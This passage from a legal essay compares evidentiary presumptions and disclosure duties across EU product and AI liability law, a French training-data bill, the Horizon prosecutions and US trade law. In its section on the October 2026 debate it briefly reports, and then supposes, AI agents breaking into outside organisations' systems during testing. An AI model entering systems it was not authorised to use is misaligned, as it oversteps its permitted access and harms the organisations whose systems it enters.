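The recital is right on these numbers, since a patient with a 30% case still loses. The critics' argument is stronger for cases above the threshold. If the patient's expert cannot reconstruct why the program doubled the dose, the maker's engineers may not be able to either, yet the maker must now disprove a defect in a system that the judge has already found too complex for ordinary proof. One side must bear the loss when neither can explain the system, and Article 10(4) puts it on the maker once a defect is likely. That seems defensible, because the maker chose to sell a pump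 whose decisions nobody could explain.

The objection is weaker for Article 10(2)(a), because a maker can avoid that presumption by obeying the order. It would have to object to the order itself. DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a March statement from the German chamber of commerce, took up this issue and urged lawmakers to preserve procedural fairness in the German bill's disclosure rules. Much depends on how readily judges find a claim plausible. If almost any injury near a device is enough, companies could face expensive orders in weak cases and a presumed defect whenever they fail to produce a document.

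### National laws and their differences

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. With less than four months to go, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as having finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

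Germany has since passed its law implementing the directive. The Bundestag approved it on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, called it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989 and expected its practical effect to become clear only with the first judgments. In Austria, a ministry draft reached parliament on 23 October, but Januschewsky had found no government bill by 4 December, five days before the deadline. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, advises other small software firms to act as if the new law already applied.

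Late transposition could hurt patients more than companies. An injured person generally cannot rely directly on a directive in a claim against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to read a presumption of defect into a statute that contains none. In a country that misses the deadline, a manufacturer could refuse disclosure in early 2027 and face only whatever penalty the old procedural law provides.

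The national laws are also starting to differ, although Article 3 forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than the directive unless the directive allows it. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe, three lawyers at Reed Smith, report that the Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive" from the "excessive difficulties" that a claimant must face under Article 10(4). Without it, the presumption might be available whenever proof is difficult, as it is in most claims about complicated products. The directive does not expressly allow states to change this threshold, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the change is lawful.

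Some countries may do too little to implement the disclosure rules in Article 9. Some are writing new rules, while others rely at least partly on their existing procedure. Belgium's government has acknowledged that Article 9 goes beyond the document production that its Judicial Code already allows. If a country kept only such a procedure, its judges might lack a clear power to make a company compile a table of incidents or explain a log in plain language.

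Denmark has proposed keeping a separate rule for distributors. Once the injured person has proved the defect, the damage and the causal link, the distributor would have to prove that it did not make the product dangerous. Reed Smith notes that this rule could also conflict with the directive, but Denmark argues that the rule falls outside the directive because it concerns the distributor's fault.

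States have more freedom over the development-risk defence. Article 18 lets them keep existing exceptions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and introduce new ones for particular product categories. Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether. Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. If nobody could have discovered the fault in the pump's program, the maker could escape liability in Germany but have to pay in Finland. Lanphear and colleagues expect claimants to consider these differences when choosing where to sue.

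## The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The 2024 product liability directive leaves out several kinds of harm that AI systems can cause, such as discrimination and losses suffered by companies. The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), COM(2022) 496, would have covered them. The Commission published it together with the draft of the product liability rules. It never became law, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

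### Claims based on fault

Under the general liability rules of most member states, a claimant must prove that someone acted wrongly, that she suffered damage and that the wrongful act caused it. Causation is difficult to prove when an AI system comes between the act and the damage. Even if a developer trained its system on poor data, the claimant has to show that the data led to the output that harmed her.

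The proposal left the meaning of fault and damage to national law and changed only how claimants could prove their case. It therefore covered any damage that national law compensates. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gave discrimination and breaches of privacy as examples, and confirmed that companies as well as individuals could claim.

| | Product Liability Directive | Proposed AI Liability Directive |
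|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | A defective product | Someone's fault |
| Who can claim | Natural persons | Natural persons and companies |
| Damage | Death, injury, damage to property or data | Whatever national law compensates |
| When a court can order disclosure | After the claimant has sued | Before or after, for high-risk AI systems only |
| Effect of disobeying the order | Presumed defect | Presumed breach of a duty of care |
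| Causal link a court may presume | From the defect to the damage | From the fault to the AI system's output |

Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) mentions people whom an AI system discriminates against in recruitment. Suppose a nurse applies to a private clinic after five years at home with her children. The clinic uses a program that scores applications and automatically rejects those with low scores. She has all the qualifications but receives a rejection within two minutes. She suspects the developer trained the program on records of past staff, few of whom had ever taken a long break.

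She has no injury and has lost no property or data, so she has no claim under the Product Liability Directive. EU equal-treatment law already makes discrimination easier to prove against the clinic as an employer. Her claim against the developer is harder, and the proposal would have helped her with it only if national law recognised such a claim.

The directive would have helped the nurse only because the program rejected her by itself. Recital 15 excluded damage from a human decision that merely took an AI system's advice into account, because the claimant could trace such damage to a person. If a recruiter had glanced at the nurse's score and pressed "reject", the directive would not have covered her claim. That seems too generous to developers, because a recruiter who follows the score without thinking adds nothing to the decision, and the nurse still has to find out why the score was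 low.

### Disclosure before a lawsuit

Article 3 of the directive dealt with high-risk AI systems, which the AI Act regulates strictly because of how they are used, such as in recruitment. The AI Act requires developers of these systems to keep documents and logs, but does not give an injured person the right to see them.

The nurse would first have had to ask the developer for the evidence, such as its tests of how the program treats career breaks. If the developer refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure before deciding whether to sue. The court would have applied much the same plausibility test and limits as under the Product Liability Directive. Early disclosure can spare the developer a lawsuit, for example if the tests show that the program ignores career breaks.

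If a claimant sued the developer and it disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, the court would have had to presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. Disobeying an order for records of the training data, for example, would have led to a presumption that the data fell short of the AI Act's quality criteria, but not to one about cybersecurity. The developer could have rebutted the presumption with evidence.

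However, refusing the nurse's first request did not trigger the presumption. Disobeying a disclosure order made before the lawsuit apparently did not either, because Article 3(5) applied only to a defendant in a claim for damages. A developer could therefore have withheld the evidence until she sued, risking only any penalties under national law. This would have made early disclosure less effective against the developers most likely to resist it.

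The proposal was clearer about destroyed evidence than the revised Product Liability Directive. A court could order a developer to preserve its records, and a developer that disobeyed faced the same presumption as one that failed to disclose evidence when ordered. Unlike the most severe measures under Rule 37(e), this presumption required no proof of intent, but it did not apply to records deleted before any order.

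### From the fault to the output

The nurse's claim requires that the poor data caused the low score and that the low score harmed her. Article 4 allowed a court to presume only the first of these causal links, and only under certain conditions.

The nurse had to establish the developer's fault, either by proving it or through the presumption in Article 3. If the system was high-risk, the developer's fault had to be a breach of the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt corrective action. The fault also had to be reasonably likely to have influenced the output. Unrepresentative training data would probably meet this test in her case. Failure to register the program with an authority would not, because registration does not affect how a program scores people.

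She then had to prove the second link without any presumption. Suppose 40 applicants were qualified for two posts, and the clinic would have chosen among them roughly at random. A fair score would have given her a 5% chance of a job, so she could not show that the program had probably deprived her of one. Many automated decisions would raise the same difficulty, which the proposal did not address, though some national laws compensate a lost chance.

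The developer of a high-risk system could have avoided the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link between the developer's fault and the system's output. This would have given developers a reason to disclose more than the directive required. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court found that link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

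Once the presumption arose, the developer could rebut it, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. It might run the nurse's application through the program again with the five-year gap filled in and everything else unchanged. If the score hardly moved, the career break had probably not caused the rejection. The developer could run this test in minutes, but the nurse could not run it without access to the program.

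### Why the Commission withdrew it

The European Commission had considered stronger rules. In its consultation, citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported strict liability (liability without fault) with compulsory insurance. Most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate and warned against fully shifting the burden of proof. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool" and deferred the question of strict liability to a review planned for five years after the directive took effect in national law.

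The European Parliament's internal market committee called even this modest version premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it, according to the Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*. The Council of the EU's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) contains a version that Commission staff updated to match the final AI Act. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, wanted to continue the work.

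The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that the stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement" and that technology companies had been pushing for simpler rules. The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) acknowledges that American opposition may have influenced the decision but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

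In July 2025, Kroet reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025) that some lawmakers and member states had tried to save the proposed directive. They failed, and the Official Journal published the notice of withdrawal on 6 October 2025 as C/2025/5423. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) traces the withdrawal to a Commission meeting on 16 July.

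Both sides said they wanted to avoid a patchwork of national rules. In 2022 the Commission had warned that without the directive, companies would face 27 different liability regimes. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive itself would have fragmented the rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She had a point, because the proposal set only a minimum. States could have kept rules more favourable to claimants, including full reversals of the burden of proof, and each would have kept its own concept of fault. But withdrawing the proposal left the same 27 regimes without even that minimum, so her argument supports a stricter EU law better than it supports having none.

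### The debate of October 2026

Calls to bring the rules back grew in autumn 2026, after AI agents reportedly gained access to outside organisations' systems during testing. On 22 October the European Parliament debated global AI governance, and much of the debate was about liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers AI testing and development. She compared AI companies with the maker of a phone charger, whom everyone would hold liable if the charger exploded in someone's house.

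Her comparison fits Europe's existing Product Liability Directive better than the withdrawn directive. The developer of an AI system that burnt down a house could already be liable under the existing directive, but it does not cover losses like the nurse's or harm to companies. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and notes that the product rules do not cover lost money. The withdrawn directive might not have helped those customers either, because it would have applied only to claims outside contract.

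Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Socialists and Greens were living on "a completely different planet" if they wanted more regulation. She thought the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Virkkunen had taken a similar view at a Dublin summit the week before. The centre-right was not entirely united, however. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime with liability requirements, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

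Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had already answered Kokalari's argument in an interview with Jahangir. He said that fines under the Act can punish a company but do not compensate anyone. He is right about compensation, since the nurse gains nothing if a regulator fines the developer, and she still cannot demand its records. Kokalari's case is stronger on prevention because a regulator can act before anyone gets hurt, although parts of the AI Act do not apply yet.

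Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance" among national governments. In Soares and Stanciuc's account of the debate, nobody explained why those governments would now agree.

Reviving the 2022 proposal would also leave a gap in disclosure. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a company's servers during a test. The company could claim under the revived text, and a court might presume that the developer's fault caused the agent's behaviour. But Article 3 allows disclosure orders only for high-risk systems. A general-purpose agent under test would often not count as one, and the company could not then use Article 3 to get the test logs. A new law aimed at such incidents would need wider disclosure rules.

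### Presumptions about training data

Authors who think an AI developer copied their work face much the same problem of proof, because they can rarely see what a model learned from. A French bill by Senator Laure Darcos would let them rely on a presumption of use. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) explains that the presumption creates no new intellectual property right and changes only the rules of evidence.

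Under the French Senate's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), which it adopted on 8 April 2026, a court in a civil dispute would presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work if any indication from the model or system's development, deployment or output made that use plausible. A provider's failure to disclose its training data would not trigger the presumption, but it would make the presumption harder to rebut. The rule would also apply to cases pending when it took effect.

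The strength of the indication depends partly on how accessible the work was. If a developer collected 90% of all freely accessible French news articles, a presumption that it used any given one would usually be right, even with no other evidence. An unpublished novel might have had only a 1% chance of reaching the training data. If the model writes a story with a similar plot, and such a story is ten times as likely if the model learned from the novel, that probability rises to about 9%. A long passage reproduced word for word would be far stronger evidence. Judges would have to decide whether a similar plot is enough to meet the "plausible" standard.

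The provider can rebut the presumption by proving that it did not use the work. Journal du Net's opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) objects that this demands an impossible proof of a negative. The objection seems exaggerated for a developer that kept its training data, since the developer can search the data for the text. It is stronger for a small company that built its product on another developer's model and has never seen the training data. The presumption establishes only use, so a provider that fails to rebut it can still argue that the use was lawful, for instance under the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining.

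The bill's sponsors hope the threat of litigation will push developers into licensing agreements. According to the Sénat, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, examined the bill in March and found no constitutional or EU-law obstacle, though it recommended some adjustments. Boero (2026) points out in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that industry groups warned some models might become unavailable in France, without naming any.

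The Senate passed the bill unanimously, but it has stalled in the National Assembly. The Assembly's culture committee left the article unchanged in June, then voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November, so the final wording may differ from the Senate's. Burnod (2026) reported in *PPL Darcos* that President Macron's party and then the far-right Rassemblement National had tried to slow the bill down. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reports that the Assembly ran out of time on 19 November without voting.

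Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reports that the European Parliament voted on 10 March for new EU-wide rules to protect creative works from AI training. The vote is not binding, since only the Commission can propose the legislation. One option is to presume that a developer used protected works if it does not disclose its training data. The developer could avoid the presumption by disclosing the data, or rebut it by proving that a particular work was not in the data.

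If nearly all developers keep their training data secret, a developer's silence would be weak evidence that it had used a particular novel. The presumption would mainly pressure developers to disclose, and its effect would depend on how much detail counts as disclosure. A list of the websites a developer copied from would help a newspaper, but a novelist whose book had circulated on pirate sites might still be unable to tell whether the developer had trained on it.

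## The Post Office Horizon cases and the presumption that a computer works

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly when it produced a record, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Unlike most of the presumptions described so far, this one helps the party that holds the technical evidence. According to Elkington (2024), more than 900 people were convicted of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on data from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system.

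Formally, the presumption is fairly mild because it shifts only the burden of production. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that once someone shows the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the record must prove that it worked. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But it does not first have to prove any basic fact about the computer, so the accused must produce evidence about a machine she may know very little about.

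### Section 69 and its repeal

The rule used to be the opposite. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, before a court could admit a computer record as evidence, the party relying on it had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made the record inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault could not have affected the record.

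In 1997 the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law, advised Parliament to repeal section 69 without replacing it. Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69*, sets out its reasons but disagrees with them. The Commission thought that most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from someone typing in the wrong data, which section 69 did little to catch. In its view, computers were also becoming harder to prove reliable as they grew more complex. A prosecutor relying on a telephone company's call records, for example, had no way to prove that the company's computer had worked. The Commission also considered the section inconsistent, because it covered a printout but not an expert's opinion based on the same computer.

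The section had proved awkward in a drink-driving case, where a lower court held a breath-test reading inadmissible because the machine's clock was wrong. The House of Lords reversed that decision in 1997 because the clock had no effect on how the machine processed the breath sample.

These are reasonable complaints about section 69, but they don't show that courts should presume the reverse. If it is hard to prove that complex systems are reliable, that is also a reason to doubt that they are. Christie points out that errors people spot immediately rarely lead to a trial, and that the dangerous errors are the ones nobody notices. He also argues that the Commission misread its sources, and reports that two of the three main experts it cited have confirmed this.

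The Post Office was among the organisations that asked for the repeal. It prosecuted its own staff and sub-postmasters, the people who run branch post offices, often in their own shops. In letters to the Commission, the Post Office (1995) called section 69 "somewhat onerous" and asked for a presumption that the machine worked. It explained that a sub-postmaster was often the only person who used the branch computer, and so the only one who could give the evidence section 69 required. Without an admission or other direct evidence, a prosecution for theft might fail.

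That was a fair point about a computer in a village shop, where the accused knew more about the machine than the prosecutor did. A minister told the House of Lords in 1998 that the Commission's proposals would simplify the law and let courts admit more evidence (Hansard, 1998). Parliament repealed section 69 the following year, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. In the same year, the Post Office installed Horizon in its branches. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which ran the system, now held the technical knowledge, but Parliament had just changed the law to suit cases where the accused knew more.

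### From a shortfall to a conviction

Horizon recorded every transaction in a branch and calculated how much cash should be there. If the branch had less, the Post Office required the sub-postmaster to pay the difference. She could not dispute the figure within the system, and she could not start a new accounting period until she had declared the accounts complete. Some sub-postmasters paid from their own savings. Others entered false cash figures to hide a loss they could not explain or afford, which was a crime even if the loss had never happened.

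Josephine Hamilton called the Horizon helpdesk 26 times between October 2003 and June 2006. The Post Office charged her with theft and false accounting over a shortfall of about £36,600, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal found no proof that any money had gone missing, and the only evidence of a loss was Horizon's figure.

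To rebut the presumption, Hamilton needed evidence that Horizon might have been wrong. Her unexplained shortfall was not enough, because either theft or a software fault could have caused it. The helpful evidence was in Fujitsu's files, which included audit data showing every keystroke in the branch. Fujitsu also kept records of its investigations into reported problems, called PEAKs, and listed recurring faults in a Known Error Log. The Post Office had a contractual right to all of this. The Court of Appeal knew of no case among the 42 before it in which the defence had received a PEAK or an entry from the error log.

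A sub-postmaster could hardly identify the record she needed without having seen it. Horizon did not alert users to bugs. Counsel for most of the appellants said that the Post Office would not consider an error unless the sub-postmaster gave its date and time, which the error log might have helped her find. One bug made a branch's accounts appear to balance while the central system recorded a discrepancy, so nobody in the branch could have noticed it. Staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed that bug in 2010, when it was affecting about 40 branches. A note for the meeting warned that information about the bug could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon".

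General requests for data also failed. When Seema Misra's lawyers requested Horizon data in 2009, Post Office staff objected to the cost, because the contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests they could make each year. After her conviction in 2010, a senior Post Office lawyer hoped the case would dissuade others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

Many of the accused never got to challenge the computer in court. Hamilton pleaded guilty to 14 counts of false accounting, and in return the Post Office agreed not to pursue the theft charge if she repaid the money. It also refused any plea that blamed the computer.

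Each conviction then made Horizon look more reliable. In January 2012 the Post Office's board heard that the business had won every criminal prosecution in which it relied on the system's integrity. These wins were very weak evidence of reliability, because if the accused cannot get the error records, the Post Office will usually win whether or not the software works.

### What the High Court found

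The records emerged because more than 500 sub-postmasters sued together. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser gave the High Court's judgment on the software in *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited*, usually cited as *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*. He found 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had a lasting effect. Even the Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies.

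| Version of Horizon | Years | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy Horizon | 2000–2010 | "Not remotely robust" |
| Horizon Online, first version | 2010–2017 | Slightly better, but its robustness was questionable |
| Horizon Online, later version | From 2017 | Relatively robust, as both sides' experts agreed |

Fraser found a material risk that each of the two earlier versions of Horizon had caused shortfalls like the claimants', but he did not decide what had caused any particular claimant's shortfall.

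He relied heavily on the PEAKs and the error log, which he called "a very good means of getting at the truth". In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee had written that one problem had "been around for years" and affected several sites most weeks. Other records showed that engineers or Post Office auditors had seen a fault, yet Fujitsu blamed the user. The claimants had lawyers, an expert and a court managing disclosure, but Fujitsu still disclosed about 5,000 more entries from the error log in September 2019, months after the trial had ended. A sub-postmaster defending a criminal charge alone had much less chance of finding the relevant entry.

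The judgment also shows how much the choice of data could matter. In 2012 a telephone bill payment of £76.09 was reversed at a branch in Lepton. The Post Office's everyday management data indicated that the sub-postmaster had reversed it, and he paid the Post Office that sum. But he feared for his reputation and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data and found that the sub-postmaster had not reversed the payment. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each audit request above a yearly allowance. Fraser accepted that nobody needed to check the audit data for every routine correction, but he saw no excuse for not checking it in a serious dispute.

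The Post Office's lawyer suggested at the trial that lightning was more likely to strike a sub-postmaster than a bug was to cause a loss in her branch. Fraser disagreed, given how many of Fujitsu's records showed possible effects on branch accounts. The comparison would have been misleading even if it were true. Suppose that 40 of 10,000 sub-postmasters steal from their branches in a year and that bugs create similar shortfalls in another 10 branches. Horizon would be right about 99.9% of branches, but 10 of the 50 sub-postmasters with shortfalls, or 20%, would be innocent. A court that knows only about the shortfall should put the probability of theft at 80%, well below any plausible standard for a criminal conviction. That probability depends on how common bugs are compared with thefts, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records needed to estimate this.

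### The failure to disclose

English law already addressed this problem through the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, which requires a prosecutor to disclose material that might reasonably undermine its case or help the defence. If the Post Office had obeyed that duty, a sub-postmaster could have used the error records to rebut the presumption.

The Court of Appeal held that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with Horizon throughout the period of the prosecutions. It had known of serious issues and could have obtained any further information from Fujitsu, and the cost of doing so was no excuse. The judges said that the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof", because it left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred while denying them the material they needed to do so. In their general conclusions, the judges relied on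 this conduct and did not blame the presumption that a computer works.

Internal documents suggest that the duty to disclose discouraged the Post Office from investigating Horizon further. In a report of August 2010, a senior manager considered an independent review of Horizon but warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court. The Post Office did not commission a review until 2012. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, told the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had vouched for Horizon in witness statements without mentioning bugs he knew about. On Clarke's advice, staff began a weekly call to collect reports of problems with Horizon. Clarke soon heard that someone had ordered the destruction of the minutes of these calls.

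The court quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 appellants. The other three appeals failed because the prosecution had not depended on Horizon's reliability, according to the court's summary, *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021). Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) gives an estimate of 736 people whom the Post Office itself prosecuted between 2000 and 2014. Parliament quashed hundreds of further convictions by statute in 2024. The Department for Work and Pensions separately prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefits fraud and in July 2026 was facing criticism for slow reviews of those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

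Section 69 would probably not have prevented this by itself. The Post Office could have offered a statement like the Fujitsu engineer's, which said he fully believed that Horizon recorded data accurately. A defence lawyer could have questioned him, but would have had little to ask about without the error log. Defendants who pleaded guilty would not have had the chance to question him at all. The presumption still made matters worse, because it let the Post Office assume that Horizon worked and wait for someone else to find the fault.

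The fairness of a rebuttable presumption therefore depends on how much access the other side has to evidence that could rebut it. The same is true of other presumptions that favour the party holding the evidence, including the EU AI Act's presumption of conformity for providers that follow approved standards.

### What could replace the presumption

Some critics of the presumption do not want section 69 back. Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* that neither rule matches how software behaves. Under both rules, a computer is either working properly or not. But almost any large program contains faults and still gives the right answer most of the time, so it is better to ask how likely it is to fail in the way the accused alleges. The Post Office's own lawyers told the Court of Appeal that nobody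 could expect a system as large as Horizon to be free of bugs.

Ladkin and his co-authors were also among nine specialists who sent the Ministry of Justice proposals for reform in November 2020, at its request (IALS, *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, 2020). One possible compromise is to keep the presumption but make it depend on disclosure. The table compares this with the other two rules in a case like Hamilton's.

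| Rule | What the prosecution must do first | If the error records stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Present presumption | Nothing | Horizon's figure stands unless the accused finds other evidence |
| Section 69 restored | Show that Horizon was working properly | A Fujitsu witness might still satisfy the court |
| Presumption that depends on disclosure | Hand over the audit data and error records | No presumption applies, and the prosecution must prove that Horizon worked |

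The third rule would have helped Hamilton most, since she would not have needed to know which record to ask for. Like the EU's product liability rules, it would leave a party that withholds evidence worse off. As with any disclosure rule, it would depend on the honesty of the party holding the records, and the accused would need an expert to read them.

The main objection to reform is the cost in routine cases. The Ministry of Justice notes that computer evidence is common in fraud and sexual offence cases and in high-volume prosecutions such as driving offences. If 200,000 prosecutions a year each needed a £500 report on the computer, the reports would cost £100 million a year, mostly for computers that nobody had questioned. Strict rules can also exclude good evidence. South Australia had a similar requirement. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Reliability and accuracy of computer-produced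 evidence* found that courts there had ruled that the conditions were not met in at least three of the few cases that considered them. It also cites a scholar's concern that such a rule can lead courts to reject evidence when nothing appears to have gone wrong.

This objection is strong against a full return to section 69 but much weaker against disclosure. An error log covers a whole system, so its owner can prepare it once and use it in every case. The Post Office could have given the same log to hundreds of defendants. A court could also require fuller proof only when the accused disputes the record and there is little other evidence. In 2025, Christie and Alistair Kelman, co-author of a book that the Law Commission had quoted, submitted a short amendment to the law. *Recommendations to government* describes their scheme as self-funded and therefore no burden on public funds.

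The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence in January 2025 on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose and how easily anyone could rebut it. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude what a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. This would keep most routine evidence outside the new rules, but the boundary is hard to draw. The ministry would also exclude breathalyser readouts, although a breathalyser calculates its result from a measurement.

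Artificial intelligence makes it even harder to say what "working properly" means. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, call both section 69 and the presumption outdated. They point to systems that identify suspects from biometric data and to generative AI that writes witness statements and crime reports. A face-matching program designed to be right 95% of the time is working properly even when it picks out the wrong person. A court would need the program's error rate for similar images, which the developer is more likely to have than the accused.

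The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its page a summary of the responses "in due course". Courts continue to presume that the computer was working correctly.

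## Adverse facts available, a US trade agency's answer to missing data

In American trade law, missing records usually hurt the company that failed to supply them, whereas in the Horizon cases they hurt the sub-postmasters who could not obtain them. The US Department of Commerce calculates extra import duties on goods sold in the United States at unfairly low prices. If a foreign producer does not cooperate, Commerce can replace the producer's missing data with unfavourable figures, known as "adverse facts available".

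A company "dumps" a product when it sells it in the United States for less than its normal value, usually the price in the producer's home market. Ikenson (2020), in *Tariffs by Fiat*, gives the example of ball bearings that cost $10 a pound at home and $8 in the United States. The dumping margin is the difference divided by the American price:

*(10 − 8) / 8 = 25%*

Importers then pay a 25% duty if a second agency, the International Trade Commission, finds that dumped imports are injuring or threatening an American industry.

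Real cases require far more data. For example, Commerce ignores home sales below the cost of production, so it has to know what the product cost to make. The foreign producer holds this evidence. Commerce sends questionnaires to selected exporters, often the largest, but it has no subpoena power to make them answer. *Striking a Balance* (2018), a Georgetown law article, points out that a federal appeals court in 2012 gave this lack of subpoena power as the reason adverse facts matter.

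### From a gap to a rate

Section 1677e of title 19 of the U.S. Code, *Determinations on basis of facts available*, sets out the procedure. Commerce must first find that necessary information is missing, or that a company withheld information, sent it late, obstructed the proceeding or supplied figures that Commerce could not verify. A related section generally requires Commerce to tell a company when its answer is deficient and give it a chance to correct it.

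If the gap remains, Commerce must fill it with "facts otherwise available". The company's reasons for not supplying the data do not matter at this stage, and the replacement need not be unfavourable to it. A producer that lost its accounts in a fire, for instance, should get a neutral substitute.

Commerce may choose an unfavourable substitute only if it also finds that the company did not act "to the best of its ability" to comply with a request. It can take the substitute from an earlier determination or review, from anything else on the record, or from the petition, which is the complaint that the company's American competitors filed to start the case.

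Those competitors want a high rate, so the law requires Commerce to check secondary information it relies on, such as a petition, against independent sources "to the extent practicable". Commerce does not have to prove that it chose the best substitute. According to an official statement on the 1994 version of the law, excerpted by the U.S. Court of International Trade, such proof would require comparing the substitute with the missing information.

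Congress loosened these limits in 2015. Commerce may now apply any dumping margin from any stage of the same proceeding, including the highest, and need not corroborate a margin it takes from a separate stage. Its choice must still reflect its evaluation of the situation that led to the adverse inference. But it no longer has to estimate what rate the company would have received by cooperating, or show that the rate reflects "commercial reality". Commerce therefore doesn't have to work out what the missing data would have shown, as a judge tries to do when drawing an inference from a missing log.

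### What counts as cooperation

The leading case on cooperation concerned a single missing conversion factor. Nippon Steel, a Japanese producer, sold some steel by its actual weight and some by a "theoretical" weight estimated from its dimensions. Commerce asked for a factor to convert one into the other. Nippon replied in December 1998 that Commerce did not need it. When Commerce asked again, the company said it could not calculate the factor because nobody ever weighed the steel in question.

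On 19 February 1999, Commerce applied the highest margin it had calculated to the affected sales. Nippon sent the conversion factor three days later. The factories had the data all along, but Nippon's staff had never asked them for it. Commerce refused the late figure.

The trade court sided with Nippon because Commerce had shown little more than a mistake. The appeals court restored the adverse inference in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Nippon Steel Corporation v. United States* (2003). It read "best of its ability" as maximum effort and required Commerce to show two things:

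1. A reasonable and responsible importer would have known that it had to keep the information.
2. The company failed to produce the information promptly because it had not kept the required records, or had not made its maximum effort to find them.

The court said that this standard allows for mistakes but does not excuse "inattentiveness, carelessness, or inadequate record keeping". Commerce does not have to prove intent.

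This is much stricter on companies than Rule 37(e). Tesla's negligent search for the Key Largo snapshot would probably have failed the *Nippon Steel* test. Carelessness is weak evidence of what the missing records contained, so the test makes more sense as an incentive to keep good records and search them properly.

Commerce can limit adverse facts to the missing data. It used them only for Nippon's theoretical-weight sales and relied on the company's own data for the rest. In a German steel plate case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (2025) considered the same partial approach after Salzgitter, a steelmaker, had failed to cooperate fully with one request. Salzgitter's final margin was 22.9%. If a company's data are too incomplete to use, Commerce can base the company's entire rate on adverse facts.

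### Steel nails from Taiwan

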